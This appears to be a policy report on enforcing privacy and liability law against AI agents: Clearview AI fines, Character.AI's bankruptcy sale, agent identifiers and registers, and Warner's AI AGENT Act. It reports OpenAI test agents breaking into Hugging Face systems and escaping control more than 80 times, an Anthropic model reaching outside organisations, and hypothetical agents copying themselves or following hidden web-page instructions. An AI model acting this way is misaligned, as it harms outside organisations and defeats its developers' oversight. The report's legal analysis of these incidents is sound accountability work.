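Private suits do not depend on a regulator's budget, but each victim's loss from a privacy violation is often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for distress if they prove it. In *Bindl* (2025), under the parallel law for EU institutions, a court awarded €400 to a man whose IP address had been sent to the United States. American federal courts require concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other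 businesses claim damages for the error. By that logic, a person might have no case if an agent has found their name but not yet passed it on. Illinois avoids some of these difficulties with a biometric data law that sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview sells the service mainly to police forces. A government would need a tool of this kind to identify everyone at a demonstration, the way Moscow's police identified the lone protester in *Glukhin*.

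Journalists made the company widely known in January 2020, so regulators had no trouble detecting the violation or finding the defendant's name. They imposed these fines:

| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
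| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in the EU total €95.7 million, and no regulator has announced receiving any of the money. Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so a European regulator would have to find company property in Europe to seize. URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* calls fines on companies without British assets "practically unenforceable".

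Britain also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had, as Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* describes. A photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, so a company might need to collect more data about people to comply with such an order.

Clearview fought the British case, and in 2023 a tribunal held that the data protection regulator, the ICO, had no power over it. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the law's territorial reach extended to Clearview. But it held that the company's activities fell outside the law's subject matter because its customers were all foreign law enforcement and national security agencies.

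The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. A private company is therefore not exempt from British data protection law merely because it works for foreign police. But the judges sent back the question of whether the £7.5 million fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) explains. Two months later, three and a half years after the fine, the tribunal let Clearview take the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

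American plaintiffs got further because Clearview and its assets were within reach of American courts. In 2022 the company settled a suit under the Illinois law by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment in a separate class action, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a claim to 23% of the company's value. That claim was then valued at about $52 million, and the people in the photographs benefit if Clearview's business grows.

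European regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations that used it could expect heavy fines. These measures help keep European police from using the tool, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from the database. The Dutch regulator also said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against them in Austria in October 2025. The risk of a conviction may deter managers who want to travel to Europe more than unpaid fines deter the company.

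### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and service credentials, and said the company was still checking whether customers were affected. Hugging Face later identified five affected customer datasets and records of searches within datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company found no bulk copying of databases in the systems it examined. The five datasets appeared to relate to OpenAI's test, which suggests that the agents weren't looking for information about people.

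Perhaps for that reason, the main lawsuits do not rest on privacy law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST seeks an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but no damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST bases its right to sue on having diverted its own staff time and money to deal with the break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

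LASST relies on AB 316, the Californian law that rules out autonomy as a defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST stresses in its complaint that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents. There is no separate user to whom judges could attribute the access, as there was in the Perplexity case. It is harder for LASST to show that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access or caused it, as the computer-crime law requires, because AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents but does not prove what OpenAI knew.

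California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, relies less on that word. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, deceiving the public and creating a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is asking for an injunction, repayment of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

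The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, the penalty for 80 of them would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count many more violations in deception cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications about medical implants.

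Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld details of the other incidents. If so, the public knows most about the incident that an outside victim noticed. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

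In Europe, the AI Act allows a larger fine, up to 3% of a developer's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

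Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In their view, legislators chose not to regulate laboratories until they market a model, and the victims can rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape. It also does not cover tests of models already on sale. Dubach notes that OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unnamed research prototype, so the date Sol reached the European market could matter. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure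 of risk assessment during internal research. That seems the better reading, since a duty to assess the risks of development would mean little if it began only at release. OpenAI could still object that the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Bankruptcy weakens most of these sanctions. A regulator that fines a bankrupt company generally has to seek payment alongside the other creditors, and the company's data may be one of the few assets it can sell to pay them. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, therapists or lovers, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026.

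Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's planned sale of its platform and user data. By their count, the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) says the attorneys general claim that each chat is linked to the user's profile, that some chats contain sexual conversations or confidences to a "therapist" character, and that the data include risk scores for users the company had flagged. Removing names would do little to protect conversations this long and personal.

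The attorneys general also pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy had told users the company did not sell personal information. The company argued that the policy already permitted a transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). If a sale would break a company's own privacy policy, American bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, before it can approve the sale. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. North Carolina's attorney general said the court later ordered one to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Data Sale*, 2026).

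Other protections depended on outsiders intervening before the sale. The draft contract left out all nine conditions that an earlier coalition of states had set, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created one day earlier, as the opening bidder and tried to keep the firm's backer secret. The judge required the company to name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

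Smirks and Pangs opened with $10 million and won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The price is about $1.50 per American account and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the chats move with the platform so that users can keep their characters and conversations, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 do not move. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

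Many users probably want to keep their chats, and deleting everything would harm them, but an adult who confided in a chatbot in 2024 did not choose the new owner. The exclusion of minors also depends on the company knowing which users are minors, and a child who signed up with a false birth date may look like an adult in its records. The court could make the buyer honour the old privacy promises and let users delete their data before the transfer. After the transfer, enforcing those terms will depend on somebody noticing a breach.

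### Where ordinary liability works and where it fails

As AI systems improve, the first step of enforcement likely to fail is detecting the violation. Hugging Face found intruders in its own systems, but if an agent identifies a woman from her forum posts, she has no break-in to discover, because the agent read only public pages. The next step likely to fail is identifying the violator. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with an AI company, and an agent may have no owner whom anyone can reach.

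Fines were already hard to collect from companies with few assets or outside the regulator's jurisdiction, as Clearview's fines show, and cheap AI worsens the problem by letting much smaller firms do similar work. A firm with two employees can close after its first fine, and limited liability usually protects the owners' savings. Legislators can easily raise penalties, but this does little to deter violators who don't expect to be caught or have nothing to lose.

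The speed of agents makes all of this worse. Li's attempts on the interviews took four minutes per person. At that rate, one agent could make 10,000 attempts in about four weeks, and a hundred agents working in parallel could make them in under seven hours, before a regulator had read the first complaint.

There is still a good case that ordinary liability is enough for the systems that matter most. The companies that develop the most capable models are few, rich and easy to identify. Existing laws on hacking, nuisance and deception apply to them, and in California AB 316 bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the system best, whereas a regulator would have to write detailed rules for technology that changes within months. Small competitors can enter the market without asking permission.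 After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI faced two suits within four months, without any new licensing scheme.

This argument is convincing for visible accidents at large developers, provided that courts can make those developers disclose the less visible ones, but much less so for covert identification by small firms and individuals. The woman on the forum may never learn why she lost a job, and even if she finds the person responsible and wins damages, they won't make her anonymous again to the people who learned her name.

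## Identifiers and public registers for agents

A court cannot award damages against someone nobody can identify. Identifiers for AI agents are meant to help investigators connect a harmful act to a person or company. Most proposals would give each agent a code, like a car's number plate, and list who is responsible for it in a register.

### Why courts need to know who acted

Hadfield and Koh trace the invention of legal identity to the growth of trade and cities, when people began to deal with strangers. As early as the fourth century BC, the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames so that it could tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, a man had to be on his village's register of citizens to own land or enforce a contract in court. Registration gave people access to legal rights as well as giving the state control over them.

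Company registration makes both sides more willing to sign a contract because each can sue the other. AI agents have no equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to create one. A law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company who is legally responsible for everything it does. But few laws hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal is normally bound only by acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" has set hardly any limits on that authority. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent like a company, which can own assets and be sued. A judgment against it would be useful only if the agent had assets a court could seize.

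*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an agent's action to a human principal, as banks tie accounts to customers. "Thick" identification tells agents apart from one another, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. In its hypothetical example, a man in 2030 lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI asks him why his house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

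Privacy law mainly needs thin identification, because the GDPR puts its duties on people and organisations. Thick identification matters if legislators want to penalise agents directly, for example by confiscating their funds.

### What an identifier names

The idea of identifiers for individual AI systems comes largely from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare an AI model to a type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 747, and an instance, roughly one user's session with a model, to an individual aircraft. Each aircraft has its own tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance and accident history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

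An identifier can name several things, and each helps an investigator in a different way.

| What it names | What an investigator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which product may have a defect | Which of its many users was involved |
| The running instance | Which session carried out the act | Who was behind it |
| The provider | Whom to ask for logs or a shutdown | Which customer gave the instructions |
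| The principal | Whom to bill or sue | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions |

Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. The identifier would link to information such as the developer's documentation and a list of past incidents. This information can go out of date. They note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's risks.

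A small register of this kind already exists as a prototype. *AICID* (2026) gives AI systems that contribute to scientific papers a permanent number and a public page. Each record lists the agent's name and type, the underlying model and version, the human operator, and the agent's published work. Publicly naming the operator suits scientific authorship, but few people would want their name publicly attached to everything their shopping agent does.

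The link to a person need not be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that an intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for a lawsuit. They add that existing login systems don't solve the problem. A service may give an agent an access token, a digital pass to a user's account, but the token works only for that service. It cannot connect what the agent did on one website with what it did on another, or show which agent created a sub-agent.

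### Who issues an identifier, and how a shop checks it

The company that runs an agent could most easily issue its code, because it knows when a session starts and whose account it belongs to. But the company may have reasons to keep quiet after an accident. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, from a workshop of 25 specialists, in which an independent registry issues the codes. A shop could ignore the code, confirm that it exists, or ask for more of the agent's profile, depending on the risk of the transaction. The registry would disclose the principal's identity if the agent caused harm and the claimant followed due legal process. The proposal needs no new legislation and could begin with companies adopting existing technical standards.

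Arbel and colleagues prefer a national register and explain how a shop would check an agent against it. The agent would sign its request with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. The register would publish a matching public key, which lets anyone verify the signature but not forge it. Browsers check the identity of websites in much the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The register could also publish limits on the agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 or an expiry date, and a transaction outside those limits would fail.

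An agent's identifier can be unreliable even if its signature is valid. Chan, Kolt and colleagues list four conditions for relying on an identifier: nobody altered it in transit, the stated issuer issued it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the issuer is trustworthy. Cryptography handles the first two well. The third is harder because anyone who copies an agent's key can sign as that agent. The fourth depends on how carefully the issuer checks applicants, which a signature cannot prove.

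Some designs have no outside issuer. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, would let agents create their own identifiers without a human sponsor, using a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). Morrison's (2026) draft technical standard, *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, describes how an agent with no person or organisation behind it could register itself. Such an identifier lets an agent build a reputation, but an injured person cannot use it to find anyone to sue.

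Reputation is a weak substitute if agents can discard it. An agent with a bad record could generate a new key and start again, although it would lose any good reputation it had. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work by Harry Pei on markets whose participants can manipulate their records. In his model, cooperation always breaks down if participants stay in the market for a long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time.

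### Copies and sub-agents

A car keeps its number plate when its driver changes, and it cannot be copied as an AI system can. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose rules for when an AI identifier continues. A new session gets a new identifier, and a saved session keeps its old one when the user reopens it. If a user asks for a different answer and then continues both versions of the conversation, each version gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. A model gets a new system code after further training.

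Links between ancestors and descendants matter most when agents delegate. Chan and colleagues imagine a fraudster whose agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have traced the internet addresses instead, so here the identifiers mainly save time. A fraudster can also break the links by pasting the old conversation into a new session by hand, or by running the agents on his own computer.

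Copying can also undermine spending limits. If an agent with a $2,000 limit makes ten copies and each presents the same permission, the copies could spend $20,000 in total unless the register adds up their purchases. The register must also keep entries for agents that no longer exist, since a dispute may begin weeks after a sub-agent finishes its task. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu say a system should work for agents that last "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

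### Standards work in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside companies. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies and researchers how to identify agents and limit their powers. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, how to tie it to a human's approval, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. Companies already use most of the standards they listed to control which people and programs can open which systems.

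The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later work might cover public-facing and individual agents. This is a sensible start, because an employer controls both its agents and the systems they use. But every customer's agent is external to an airline or a hotel, so the first phase will not help much with disputes between strangers.

The work is moving slowly. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary and is still inviting comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project plan as a future step. NIST has gone further on credential theft, publishing final guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026), which would make it harder for a thief to impersonate someone else's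 agent.

Companies that answered a separate NIST inquiry broadly agreed that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but need to be extended to cover agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several asked for credentials that can be revoked at machine speed. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

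### Werbach's three tiers

NIST's work covers the technology for identifying agents. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a legal framework in which operators choose how far to register an agent and receive more benefits if they accept more obligations.

Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier that lets the legal system identify it, much as a business number does for a sole trader.

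Standard registration also records defined attributes of the agent and creates what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object". He compares this to incorporation, which brings a company into existence in law. The operator receives legal protections, and Werbach names limited liability as an incentive. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and an agent's operator could have their liability capped in a similar way. If the operator abused this protection, a court could set it aside and reach the operator's other assets, as courts do when they pierce the corporate veil.

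Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the operator fails to meet its obligations. A smart contract, a blockchain program that can hold and release money under set conditions, would administer the bond. The operator must also adopt a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and computers can read, to govern disputes. A customer with a claim would then have a procedure to follow and a fund to collect from.

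Werbach expects the scheme to sustain itself without government mandates. Insurers could use the register to estimate risks and sell cover. That cover would make registered agents more attractive to do business with, which would draw in more operators. Officials would also not need to track down everyone who stays out, as they would under a mandate. A legislature or the courts would still have to recognise the liability cap, because a private register cannot limit what an injured stranger may claim in court.

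### Whether dangerous agents would join

A wealthy travel company would have good reason to register its agents, because a cap on liability would protect its assets and it has no wish to hide from its customers. A two-person firm that sells the names of anonymous writers would have reason not to register. It may have few assets to protect, and an identifier would help its victims trace it. Someone who releases an agent to commit fraud would gain even less from registering.

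Limited liability might also attract operators who are careless rather than malicious. Suppose an agent could cause $1 million of damage and its operator posts a bond of $50,000. If liability is capped at the amount of the bond, the victims could be left $950,000 short, and the operator has less reason to take precautions than it would without the cap. Werbach says the legal structures should reflect the level of risk, which presumably means larger bonds for more dangerous agents. But somebody has to estimate the danger in advance, and an operator who wants a small bond has a reason to understate it.

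The privacy seals that websites once displayed are a discouraging precedent. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dubious sites apparently had more to gain from looking respectable. The comparison is imperfect, because being listed in Werbach's basic tier does not certify anything about an agent's behaviour, but customers may still assume that a registered agent is safe.

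Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration will not be enough, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so could not have insisted on a registered one. Some agents will present false credentials to people who don't know how to check them. Buyers of illegal goods want anonymity as much as the sellers do. Other businesses will prefer not to ask, since checking costs money and may lose them customers.

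One proposal would eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to check the registration. The duty on businesses is more useful, because a regulator can find a bank or a cloud company much more easily than an anonymous operator. The AI AGENT Act, a narrower proposal before Congress, includes a federal register. Even a compulsory register would miss some of the agents that people run on their own machines.

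Voluntary tiers still seem worth having for ordinary commerce, where most operators are honest and most disputes arise from mistakes. They would do little about covert identification, where the operator's business depends on staying hidden.

### Checking legal terms as the agent acts

Werbach's bond and dispute terms help after something has gone wrong. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) want legal checks to happen while the agent is acting. They published their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November. They argue that current technology can confirm that an agent had permission to open a database, but not who was legally entitled to grant that permission or who is responsible for what the agent did.

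Under AULA, an operator registers each AI system or dataset as a legal object and anchors it to at least one identified legal person. Each object is cryptographically linked to "smart legal instruments", which are legal terms that software can apply. When an agent acts, the software checks the act against those terms. A further clause can incorporate the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. The design also includes a "legal kill switch", which revokes an agent's authority.

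For the trip-booking agent, a term might require approval before any health data leaves the mailbox, but it would work only if the software recognised the colleague's message as health data. A price limit is easier to enforce because the software only has to compare two numbers. Vague legal standards are as hard for AULA as for the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because a judge may later disagree with how the software interpreted them.

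Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limits: the drafting of the terms, consistency after the act, liability that remains under the common law, participants outside the framework, and dependence on the framework itself. Their open questions include who should govern the registry, what attacks the system must withstand, what legislation it needs, and how to validate it empirically. Without that validation, nobody knows how often AULA would block a lawful purchase or allow an unlawful one. AULA is also more demanding than Werbach's scheme, because an operator must translate legal obligations into terms that software can apply before the agent acts.

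### A disputed hotel booking

Suppose a traveller gives his agent a standing allowance of $2,000 a month and asks it to find a hotel room near a conference. The agent passes the task to another company's specialised agent, which books a non-refundable suite for $1,900. He notices the charge three weeks later and says he never wanted a suite.

Without a register, the hotel has the guest's name, a card token and an internet address that belongs to a cloud company. None of these shows which software made the booking. The traveller's provider has a log, but it ends where its agent handed the task to another company's agent. That company may be hard to identify, and it may have deleted the session. The traveller asks his card issuer for a refund. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit does not apply if the person using the card had apparent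 authority. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers an agent with a standing allowance. The card network will probably decide who bears the loss before anyone establishes what happened.

The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* argues that commerce between agents needs systems for identity, agreements and resolving disputes, as well as a way to pay.

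With a register, the booking request carries the specialised agent's identifier and signature. The hotel checks them and finds the company that runs the agent, a link to the traveller's own agent, and the limits on its authority. If the traveller set a maximum of $1,500 for one booking, the request fails the check and the hotel declines it, so there is no dispute. If he set no maximum, the hotel accepts. When he complains, a court or arbitrator can follow the link from one company to the other and ask both for their logs.

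The logs might show that his agent asked for "a room near the venue", and that the other agent chose the suite because of hidden instructions on a web page. The register helps him find the companies that hold this evidence, but it doesn't establish who should pay. Under Werbach's full tier, the parties would also have agreed on how to resolve disputes and on a bond to collect from. Under AULA, a term requiring approval for non-refundable bookings above $1,000 could have stopped the purchase.

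For a $1,900 loss, a refund through the card network is still likely to be quicker and cheaper than any of this. A register would be more useful if the agent had made a cryptocurrency payment, which no bank can reverse, or if the loss were large enough to justify a lawsuit.

Identifiers and registers would be less useful to a woman whom an agent has identified from her forum posts. She had no transaction with the agent, so it never had to show her an identifier. The forum could ask for one instead. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that online services slow down, but not block, software that presents no identifier. A forum that did this would make it harder to copy thousands of comment histories anonymously, and might have a record of which registered agents had read hers. An attacker who downloaded an old archive of the forum would leave no such record.

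## The AI AGENT Act: registration with duties to protect user data

Werbach's register would cap the liability of operators who register. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would instead give registered companies the right to send their agents into the country's largest online platforms. In return, the agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove, and the companies could not sell what the agents learned. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the bill one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents that consumers use.

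### The bill and its prospects

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. Bills lapse if both chambers have not passed them when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With a month left and no co-sponsor listed, S. 5051 will almost certainly lapse, and someone would have to reintroduce it under a new number.

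Senator Mark Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, which he first proposed in 2019 and reintroduced in 2025, would let people appoint a trusted service to manage their accounts on communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly American users (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). The AI AGENT Act extends this idea to shopping, personal finance and AI services.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner had published a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June and asked for comments. Warner seems to have changed little in the three weeks before he introduced the bill, S. 5051. Both versions are 25 pages long and cite the same existing statutes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill matches the draft on delegation, platform access, duties, registration and penalties. Specific deadlines and thresholds may still have changed.

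### From delegation to deregistration

Under the June draft, a user of a large platform may appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage their purchases, interactions, posts and account settings there on the same terms as the user. The user must expressly authorise the agent for a limited scope and be able to withdraw that permission. The definition covers any "software-based agent", so a simple script could qualify as well as a language model.

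Before an agent uses a platform's interface, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC may accept self-attestation, the provider's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or a private certification body that it recognises then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft does not expressly require the provider to wait for the result. A careless company could therefore handle thousands of accounts for six months before anyone checked its statement. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies with its duties, so much would depend on how reliable the certifiers are.

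People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers and would have to register. The scheme would therefore cover hobbyists with open-weight models, at least those who want to use the official interface.

Platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States would have to maintain an interface for registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Warner's office argues in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that without these requirements, dominant platforms could steer users towards their own products.

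Platforms could still set security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC for publication. A platform that turns away an agent for failing to meet its standards would have to give the provider its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem. Warner's staff suggested 14 days, in square brackets to show that the figure was unsettled. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence.

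The FTC could deregister a provider that breaks its duties or whose agents break theirs. Platforms could refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly helps with fraud, or if its user has withdrawn consent.

This combination of registration and duties is closer to a licence than the word "registration" suggests, because the provider accepts conditions and can lose its permission. But there is no advance review, and operating without registration is not generally illegal. The draft allows platforms to refuse unregistered agents but does not require them to.

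Access is nonetheless a better incentive for an honest company to register than a liability cap. A start-up whose agent compares prices cannot operate if the big stores block it. But a firm that identifies anonymous writers from public pages has no use for an official connection to a store.

### Duties that users cannot waive

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put the client's interests first. The June draft turns this into six duties, which would apply to the trip-booking agent roughly as follows.

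| Duty | What it requires | The trip-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | No action that benefits the agent at the user's expense, foreseeably harms the user, or departs from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations | It may not choose a dearer hotel because the hotel pays its provider a commission |
| Care | The skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in the same position | It checks the conference dates before buying a non-refundable ticket |
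| Security | Reasonable protection for user data | It has safeguards against strangers' emails that tell it to forward the mailbox |
| Limited use of data | Only what the delegated service reasonably needs; no advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or other secondary commercial use | Its provider may not use the traveller's messages to target luggage advertisements |
| Records | A real-time record of its actions, open to the user | The traveller can check what it booked and when |
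| No onward delegation | No transfer of authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission | It asks before handing the hotel search to a specialised agent |

Most of these duties resemble rules elsewhere in privacy or commercial law. Unusually, users cannot waive them by contract, by accepting a provider's terms or by consenting in some other way. Even ordinary fiduciary law is often more flexible, since a lawyer's client can accept many conflicts of interest once told about them.

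Privacy statutes usually let a company do more with customers' data if they agree or don't object. In California, a business covered by the state's privacy act may generally sell an adult's purchase history until the customer opts out. The GDPR is stricter and requires a legal ground, which valid consent can supply. Under Warner's bill, an agent's provider could not sell the history even with the customer's consent. State privacy laws would still apply except where they conflict with the bill.

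A fixed rule suits agents because consent is particularly weak evidence here. People who give an agent access to their mailbox cannot know what it will read over the next year, and the agent might accept another company's terms without showing them. However, Davis Wright Tremaine expects the rule to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees, so people who would exchange their shopping data for a free agent would lose that choice. That loss seems acceptable because the data may include other people's messages, which those users have no right to trade away.

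The ban on "secondary commercial" use may also prevent a provider from training its next model on users' data. A provider could argue that training improves the service the user asked for. If courts rejected that argument, the ban would be stricter than the position EU governments adopted in October, which would let companies train on personal data unless people object.

The duties protect the user better than they protect other people. The draft defines user data as information that an online provider handles and that is linked or reasonably linkable to "a specific person". That wording could cover the colleague's message about her surgery, in which case the agent's provider could not sell it. But the agent owes loyalty to the traveller, and only he can ask for its records. If he tells it to identify a pseudonymous reviewer, the ban on unrelated uses does not help the reviewer, because identifying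 her is the service he delegated.

### A provider that sells purchase histories

Suppose a small company offers a free shopping agent to 200,000 people. It registers by self-attestation, connects to several large stores and sells its users' purchase histories to a data broker for $3 each, or $600,000 in total. Its terms of service include a clause under which users agree to the sale.

The clause would help the company in most of the country today, but it would have no effect under S. 5051. Removing the users' names would not help either if someone could reasonably link the purchases to them, and a year of orders with delivery towns and dates may well be enough to do that. The company could not easily claim that it didn't know the terms, because it told the FTC when it registered that it met them.

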